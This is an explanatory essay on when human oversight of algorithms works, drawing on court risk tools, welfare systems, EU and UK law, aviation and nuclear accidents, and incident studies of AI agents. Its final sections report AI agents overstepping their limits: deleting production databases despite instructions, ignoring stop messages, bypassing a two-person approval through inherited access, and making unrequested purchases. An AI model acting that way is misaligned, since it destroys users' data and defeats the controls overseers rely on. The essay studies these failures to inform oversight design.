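Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges systematically departed from the tool, and that introducing it did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

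Whether these departures were mistakes depends on the purpose of sentencing. Virginia's tool adds 13 points for a defendant under 30 but only nine for an older one who has been to prison at least five times. A judge may accept that young people reoffend more and still think youth is a reason for mercy. Judges were also found to depart from the tool toward longer sentences for Black defendants, which is much harder to defend. The Washington Informer reports that after Virginia adopted the tool, Black defendants were four percentage points more likely than white ones to go to prison and received sentences 17% longer. Those figures combine the effects of the scores and the overrides, so they don't show how much of the gap came from the overrides.

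Algorithms are not always better than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing the research in *Man and Machine*, describe a study in which a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, was harsher than judges deciding without it and wrongly classified more people as likely to reoffend. The first randomized trial in a court tested the same tool in 1,891 cases. The judge followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but receiving them made no significant difference to the rate of wrong decisions. Only one judge took part, as Grimon and Mills point out, so the result may not hold for others.

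### Why some overrides help and others harm

Extra information is part of the explanation, but bail judges have plenty of it. They can see the defendant, read the police report and hear from lawyers, though much of what they learn this way has little to do with whether the defendant will turn up in court. On a child-welfare hotline, the extra information is the allegation itself, which is the reason a decision is needed. The Colorado tool did not have the allegation, and its relevance is obvious without any special insight.

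Whether a person can catch an algorithm's mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. In Allegheny County, many of the wrong scores contradicted facts in the county's own files, so a careful reader could avoid the error. A bail algorithm with perfect data will still be wrong about many defendants because it predicts the future, and nothing in the file shows which ones. The monitors in Sele and Chugunova's experiment faced this second kind of error and did not find it either.

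Judges also get poor feedback. They may hear about a defendant who committed a crime after release, but they can never learn that someone they jailed would have behaved well. This could teach them to be too strict, and the reaction to a single violent case fits that explanation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in laboratory studies, people predicted reoffending relatively well when they learned after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse when they didn't.

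Decision time doesn't neatly separate the good cases from the bad, because bail judges and the Colorado teams both decided within minutes. Judges sit alone, but the team members divided the work, with one looking up a record while another took notes, and they discussed the case until they all agreed. The trial didn't compare teams with individuals, so the idea that teamwork helped is a guess, though a reasonable one.

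A heavier workload can make oversight impossible. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

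Incentives worked against the public even more strongly in Australia's Robodebt program, which ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices where the two didn't match. Employees were supposed to check the notices and could stop wrong ones, but management had set targets for how many went out, and stopping a notice would have hurt an employee's performance figures. Many employees processed the notices without a proper review.

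Judges have a different reason to follow a machine's recommendation, which is that they could share the blame with its designers if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores before 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation to be lenient if the score was low or moderate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the scores. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, because the prediction hadn't changed.

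This increase is compatible with the small rise in releases, because Albright counted decisions not to demand money, and defendants who could afford bail would have been released either way.

Fear of blame can also push judges toward detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, but an agency that measured the quality of oversight by how often officials agreed with the tool would have recorded an improvement before each election.

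### The argument against requiring a human

Many governments have responded to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee each decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that do this in some form. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if "meaningful human review" follows.

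His first objection is that the policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the research suggests they can't do so reliably. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can.

The other, more serious objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes matters worse, because it lets agencies use tools they couldn't otherwise justify. The public feels protected, nobody examines the tool as closely as they should, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk who approved the decision. An unreliable algorithm under human review may therefore do more harm than a ban would, or than an algorithm that had to be good enough to work alone.

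There is some evidence that a human's presence reassures people regardless of what the human does. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people to judge a city's system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Some read that the system was fully automated, and others that a human made decisions with it. Participants rated the second version more competent and better intentioned, and those who thought the decision-maker was able and honest also tended to think the process was fair. Participants had no evidence about whether the human corrected any errors. Two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness, so the effect may depend on how researchers describe the human's role.

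Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than having governments let algorithms decide alone or never use them. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable, and provide evidence that people make better decisions with it and that any human oversight it relies on works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved these reasons. If the algorithm was untrustworthy or violated basic rights, adding human oversight wouldn't make it acceptable.

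### Replies, and conditions for oversight that works

The child-welfare studies are the best evidence against Green's empirical objection. They show that trained staff with independent information can avoid many of a tool's mistakes, and that giving such staff a tool can protect children. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude, contrary to Green, that because software faults are always possible, agencies should keep people who are free to override the software.

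But the Colorado trial is also a good example of what Green asks for. The agency tested the tool together with the people who would use it, and measured harm to children with outside data. The trial also shows that waiting for evidence can harm children, since those in the group without scores had more injuries. Unaided human judgment is not a safe default, so an agency that requires proof that an algorithm works should examine its current practice just as critically.

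A different reply is that officials defer to machines less than critics fear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of overreliance in the court studies, where judges often override recommendations. This weakens the case that automation bias is the main problem in courts, but it doesn't justify the policies that Green criticizes, because a judge who overrides often and badly is no better a safeguard than one who never overrides.

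The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the system must let the operator intervene, and the operator must have the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that suit the role. Polish job advisers often lacked the freedom to override, and Robodebt's targets undermined the intentions that oversight requires.

The last condition is easy to overlook. The same EDPS paper describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI. Participants were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests first. An overseer who shares the organization's goals may not want to correct a system that serves those goals unfairly.

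The bail judges seem to satisfy all four conditions. They can override, they have the file and the defendant in front of them, they are independent, and most presumably want to get the decision right. Ninety percent still did worse than the algorithm. The conditions may be necessary, but none of them requires the judge to be skilled at making the decision.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They list knowledge and skills, the technology and the organization among the things it depends on. They also distinguish how much is expected of the overseer. Taking over when a system has stopped working is the least demanding task. Finding the system's errors is harder, and getting person and machine to do better together than either would alone is harder still. A policy that only requires "oversight"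 doesn't specify which of these an agency has to achieve.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who corrects single outputs from the people who watch the system over days or weeks and redesign it. Allegheny County needed both, because a worker who investigated a family despite a low score protected that family's children but did not prevent a wrong score for the next family with missing data. The staff's many good decisions apparently did not expose the fault. The tool displayed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the zeros if they had also seen the data behind it. They add that workers might equally have trusted the displayed data and stopped checking the original records.

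### What the law now requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person if they are "based solely on automated processing". Where it allows such decisions, it calls for safeguards, which Yurrita and colleagues summarize as letting the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The human who intervenes needs the competence and authority to change the result.

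According to the EDPS, an agency cannot avoid making "solely" automated decisions just by adding an employee who approves every output. The EDPS considers a process automated in effect if operators accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, and it advises organizations to presume that this is the case where operators rely heavily on recommendations. The EDPS offers this as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law.

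Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further for systems that the act classes as high-risk, which include many used in welfare, policing and hiring. It requires people to oversee these systems. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that these people should understand the system's limits, be aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop an output. They must therefore have actual power to intervene as well as formal authority. But it is easier to check that a person can override a system than that the person's overrides help, so a court could probably comply even if its judges' overrides did not improve bail decisions.

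The act, as adopted in 2024, was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare and hiring.

The newest rules in the United States come from the states. California's SB 947, which concerns employers' use of automated decision systems, became law on September 30, 2026 and takes effect in July 2027.

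The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in a report of September 14, 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system's output hasn't already shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes this statement and adds that reviewers also need enough time, and permission to act on their view.

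This kind of independence is hard to arrange if the reviewer sees the output first. An agency could have officials record their own assessment before the score appears. In Colorado, the team read out the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, which partly serves the same purpose.

The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but these recommendations are not law. The government's deadline to reply has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

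### The power to override and the right to contest

Article 22 lists human intervention and the right to contest a decision separately, and the two serve different purposes. An official inside the agency usually overrides a decision before it takes effect, and only if something looks wrong to her. Someone outside the agency usually contests a decision afterwards, and may know that it is wrong even when everything in the file looks right.

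That person often has the most local knowledge of anyone involved. Kentucky's tool rated defendants without a permanent address as high-risk, on the assumption that they would miss their court dates. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept that her homeless clients come back to court with the charity's help. A judge could release such a defendant despite the score, but only if someone told the judge about the help.

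To contest a decision, people have to know that it exists and that a machine influenced it. They also need reasons that apply to them. Crick points out that a general explanation of how a system works may not cover what happened in their case. The EDPS asks organizations for explanations clear enough for people to understand and challenge the result.

A right to contest can't replace an official's power to override. When the Colorado teams decided not to investigate a report, the family often never learned of the report. A child the tool wrongly rated as safe could not appeal, so an attentive social worker was the only protection. Contesting also takes time, confidence and sometimes a lawyer, and the people with the least of these may be most often subject to such systems.

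People still need the right to contest automated decisions when officials have the power to override them. A welfare recipient who got a wrong debt notice from Robodebt knew what she had earned, while the employee who was supposed to check the notice had a target to meet. If she contested the notice successfully, the agency would cancel her debt, but the income-matching would keep producing the same error for others until someone compared the complaints and changed the method.

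## Accident and incident reports, from aircraft to AI agents

After a serious accident, investigators reconstruct what happened second by second. Their reports cover a few events rather than thousands of decisions, but unlike studies of profits or court records, they can show which control a person reached for, what the displays showed at that moment, and how much time was left. This makes them good evidence of how an intervention can fail.

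Accident reports can't show how often human intervention fails. Nobody investigates a flight on which the pilot corrected the computer and landed on time, so overrides that prevent harm rarely leave a record. The many occasions when a pilot rightly left the computer alone rarely leave one either. Even a complete set of accident reports would therefore do little to establish the net gain from overrides, because that requires counting the good ones as well as the bad.

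### Limits that pilots can and can't exceed

Aircraft designers have to decide what happens when the pilot asks for something the computer considers dangerous. The two largest manufacturers made different choices.

On the Airbus A330, electrical signals from computers move most of the control surfaces, with no direct mechanical link to the pilot's controls. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, explains that in "normal law" these computers detect when the aircraft is nearing certain limits, such as a maximum speed or bank angle, and move the control surfaces to keep it within them. The pilot can't exceed these limits by pulling harder. Pilots get more authority as the automation breaks down. After some kinds of failure the computers drop part of this protection ("alternate law"), and after further failures they drop all of it ("direct law"), so the control surfaces follow the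 pilot's stick.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls Airbus's limits on pilot inputs "hard" and Boeing's "soft". A Boeing pilot gets a warning and, on models such as the 777, feels the controls stiffen, but can override the limit by using more force, even if this takes the aircraft outside the range its manufacturer considers safe. The paper reprints a summary of both philosophies from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, according to which Boeing gives the pilot final authority, while Airbus rules out automation that works against the pilot within the normal flight range "except when absolutely necessary for safety".

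There is a good case for each kind of limit. The hard limit on an Airbus lets a frightened pilot pull back as hard as she likes without having to judge where the limit is, while a Boeing pilot can overstress the aircraft if the alternative is hitting a mountain. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. The records can't show which kind of limit is safer, because the aircraft differ in many other ways. But a hard limit clearly depends on the computer having correct data.

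### Qantas flight 72

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief spikes of false values. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Warnings kept sounding that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast, and he switched to other instruments because he didn't trust his own.

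Two minutes after the first false data, the nose dropped sharply. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the ATSB found that the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. The drop threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

The computers had pushed the nose down because of false readings of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the aircraft stalls. The computers compared readings from all three units, and if one differed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This almost always worked, but a second spike in the readings exactly 1.2 seconds after the first could get past the check. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), this was the only such case in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus then redesigned the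 calculation.

The crew had a separate "off" button on the overhead panel for each half of the faulty unit, which might have helped. But the fault message concerned the half that tracks the aircraft's position and motion, while the false angle came from the half that measures the outside air. Before the first drop, no message warned of any problem with the flight controls.

Afterwards the crew worked through the messages on their display, including an instruction to switch a flight computer off and on again. The ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009), records a second, smaller drop shortly after they switched it back on. The restart may not have caused the drop, but following the display's instructions hadn't solved the problem. The crew eventually concluded that the display wasn't giving them useful information and phoned the airline's engineers in Sydney.

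The captain had formal authority over the aircraft and immediately made the right movement, but for two seconds he could not control it. A better button would not have helped in so short a time, but more fastened seat belts would have. At least 60 seated passengers had theirs unfastened, and people without belts had more injuries and more severe ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the 737 MAX had longer to act and controls that worked, but two of the aircraft still crashed. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added a function called MCAS, which was active when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If either of two sensors showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS adjusted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down.

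The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes how pilots could intervene when MCAS moved the tail. They could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they stopped using the switches. They could also use two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor, then adjust the tail by hand. The first method was a temporary override, which is useful when a driver may forget to switch a sound system back on, but here it returned control to a system that was still acting on false data.

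On October 29, 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than its counterpart. The crew countered the first nose-down movements, then extended the flaps, and the movements stopped for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, the automated function behind these movements, acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but only partly in the last few cases. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, according to The Independent's report on the Indonesian investigation.

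A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They hadn't been told about MCAS either, but they noticed that something was repeatedly pushing the nose down. The captain turned the motor off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. Not knowing about MCAS therefore made recovery harder but not impossible. This successful override is in the public record only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

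It also didn't lead to a repair that protected the next crew. The NTSB reports that after landing, the captain told an engineer about disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. Its account mentions no report of the automatic movements or the cutout switches, which would have helped the next crew most.

By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, pilots had more information from a Boeing bulletin and an FAA emergency directive. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, reprints both in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second nose-down movement. The switches were the right control, but by then the aircraft was already hard to fly without the electric motor. The tail was still pushing the nose down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column.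 About half a minute before impact, the motor moved again, which suggests that someone had switched it back on. Five seconds later MCAS brought the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had counted on pilots to stop an unwanted MCAS movement. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. On the three real flights, the false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts about speed and altitude. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A company that relies on an override for safety needs to test it with the distractions that will accompany a real failure.

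### Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had working controls and plenty of time, and they used the controls to stop a machine that was operating correctly. Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. A control room light went out, which showed only that the valve had received the electrical signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

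About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the cooling system. No instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure. That level was rising, and they had learned in training not to let the tank fill up, so within minutes they shut off one pump and cut back the flow from another. Water continued to escape, and about half the core eventually melted.

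A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded in 1979 that the Three Mile Island accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on. They took more than two hours to close a backup valve and stop the leak. That was plenty of time to correct the mistake, but the instruments and more than a hundred alarms had not made clear what it was.

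The operators at Three Mile Island could have been warned, because a similar intervention was already on record. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a similar reactor, also cut back emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. The reactor escaped serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send out clearer instructions, but these didn't reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

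At Three Mile Island, an interlock that kept operators from turning off the pumps would probably have saved the reactor, because the automatic system was reacting to a real loss of water while the operators were relying on a misleading indicator. On the 737 MAX, a similar rule against disconnecting the motor would have removed the control that saved the earlier Lion Air flight. The MAX's automatic system was acting on a false sensor reading, and the pilots could feel that something was wrong. It's therefore hard to draw a general rule from these accidents about whether people or automation should have final authority.

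Kahn and colleagues explain that two American missile defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, have similar automatic functions, but the Army trained its crews to trust the machine, while the Navy gave more of the decisions to people. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, which killed three people. In some of these, an operator had approved an attack on a target that the system had wrongly identified. In 1988, AEGIS correctly showed a civilian airliner climbing, but the crew of the USS Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

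### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used Three Mile Island as one of her main examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over what the system did absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The person blamed is usually the nearest operator, because their action or failure to act comes last and is easy to describe.

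Another of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted the speed measurements and the autopilot shut off, so the pilots had to fly by hand, a skill that automation had given them few chances to practice. They stalled the aircraft and didn't recognize the stall, although a warning sounded. Kahn and colleagues attribute the crash to both human error and poor design, because so many alerts went off that it was very difficult to understand what was happening. A report that said only that the pilots stalled the aircraft would leave out the reasons they did so.

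Green raises the same problem when he objects that human oversight policies let an agency blame the clerk who approved a decision. Investigators can help by examining the system's design as well as the actions of the last person involved. The Indonesian report on Lion Air 610 states that its recommendations never imply blame or liability, but The Independent still wrote of "primary blame" in its coverage.

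The nearest person doesn't always take the blame, though. In the Lion Air case, much of the criticism fell on Boeing. Kahn and colleagues observe that Americans usually hold drivers responsible for road accidents, but often blame the software when an automated car crashes. They consider this explanation incomplete too, because drivers do misuse these systems. Operators also sometimes have real control and use it badly. Calling every operator a crumple zone would excuse mistakes that better-prepared people would have avoided. To tell the difference, one has to ask again what the person could do, what she knew, and how long she had to act.

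### What goes wrong with AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code or booking a trip, with some independence. Its user may have no training or control room, and may not be watching.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures involving both people and AI agents. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for products they counted as agents, for a tag used by the databases and for words such as "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against news reports and kept the 695 in which a deployed system had caused harm through its interaction with people.

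They then sorted the incidents by type of failure, using 12 types they developed from the cases, and by level of autonomy, either low or high. At low autonomy the user takes part in each step, while at high autonomy the agent leads and the user only delegates, approves or watches. The table shows how many incidents involved each type of failure. Many incidents involved more than one type.

| Stage | Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
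|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | People don't know that they're dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| During the task | They can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| During the task | They can't see what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 |
| During the task | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| During the task | It goes beyond what the user asked for | 170 | 91 |
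| After an error | Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| After an error | People see the problem but have no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| After an error | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| After an error | Nobody can undo or properly repair the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behavior drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
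| Over time | It uses permissions beyond their original purpose | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | People become unhealthily dependent on it | 49 | 5 |

Most types of failure are more common at low autonomy, but lack of time is a clear exception. Of the 60 cases in which people had no time to stop a visible problem, 54 happened at high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The company's staff were in much the same position as the Qantas captain, except that the captain was able to regain control two seconds later.

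These numbers are not failure rates, because the databases don't count how often people used each system without trouble. They collect what journalists and others report, which probably favors dramatic cases and well-known products. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 incidents in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of types of failure is more reliable than the counts.

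Wang and colleagues conclude that failures depend less on the underlying model than on the agent's setup, particularly how much it does between human checks. They also argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of failures but doesn't prevent them. The cases make the first claim plausible, though the researchers didn't test one model in different setups. The evidence doesn't fully support the second claim. All 12 failures occur at both levels of autonomy, but a collection of only failures can't show whether less autonomous agents fail less often.

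### Between full delegation and shutdown

Wang and colleagues found that people could easily hand a task to an agent but had few ways to limit it, short of switching it off. In one case, a director at Meta watched an agent start to delete her email. She repeatedly sent it messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she got to her computer and ended the program. By then she had lost more than 200 messages. Companies, too, sometimes had no option between full operation and shutdown. When a design tool from the software company Figma kept copying Apple's weather app, Figma disabled the whole feature.

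Instructions given in advance can fail as well. A company's founder had told the coding agent Replit not to change anything, but it deleted his production database anyway. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, so it can still do what the user prohibited. Users need something like the reverse of an Airbus limit, a restriction on the machine that it can't override.

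Even a real boundary can fail if the agent has a person's permissions. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. Its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access, got around this requirement, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An approval step can also become a formality if the person clicks "yes" every time.

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A version that could search but not pay would have returned a list. Other remedies, such as an undo function, have to be in place before the agent starts, because adding them later won't restore a backup it has already deleted. Agents can also harm people who have no way to control them. While testing what a gym's booking system would let it do, one agent removed a stranger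 from the waiting list and couldn't restore the person's place.

The finding that users lack intermediate controls rests on three of the failure types, in which people couldn't limit the agent, couldn't stop it, or couldn't repair the damage. These account for at most 165 of the 695 incidents. The researchers didn't survey which controls products offer, and cases where a control worked would normally not appear in the databases. Interviews with software developers show that some agents do have such controls.

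### How developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee software agents. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

Some developers used controls between delegation and shutdown. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and others ran agents in a closed test environment. But another had kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over what an agent did. Users may therefore lack a control because the product doesn't offer one, because they don't know about it, or because setting it up takes too much effort.

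Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They preferred to break a job into small pieces and plan each one carefully, so that mistakes would be easier to find afterwards. Those who tried to correct an agent halfway through found that this didn't work reliably. One in effect had to stop the agent to make a small correction because, he said, it didn't get back on track even with the right information. "I have to sort of stop it and then update my prompt", he explained.

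Reviewing the agent's work afterwards was the developers' main safeguard, and they took shortcuts there too. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on automated tests or skimmed the code for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they knew least about. One released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said he had reviewed every line and they "looked legit". After each correction, the developer had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts of it.

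Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can check everything an agent produces. That may be right, but the interviews don't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Nearly all had given their agents fairly small tasks, and skipping the monitoring is more dangerous when an agent works for hours.

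Usage data can show how often people step in, which interviews and incident reports can't. Anthropic published some for its coding agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between two user messages) compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. The two groups may also have given the agent different kinds of work.

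An interruption rate doesn't show whether the interruptions helped. A developer who interrupts an agent may have prevented a disaster, added a detail she had forgotten, or stopped the agent when it was about to get the task right. Wang and colleagues want incident databases to record how many steps the agent took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. Companies that run agents could go further, because their logs also contain interruptions where no incident occurred. They could take a random sample of these and let a copy of the agent finish each task in a closed test environment to see what the person had prevented.
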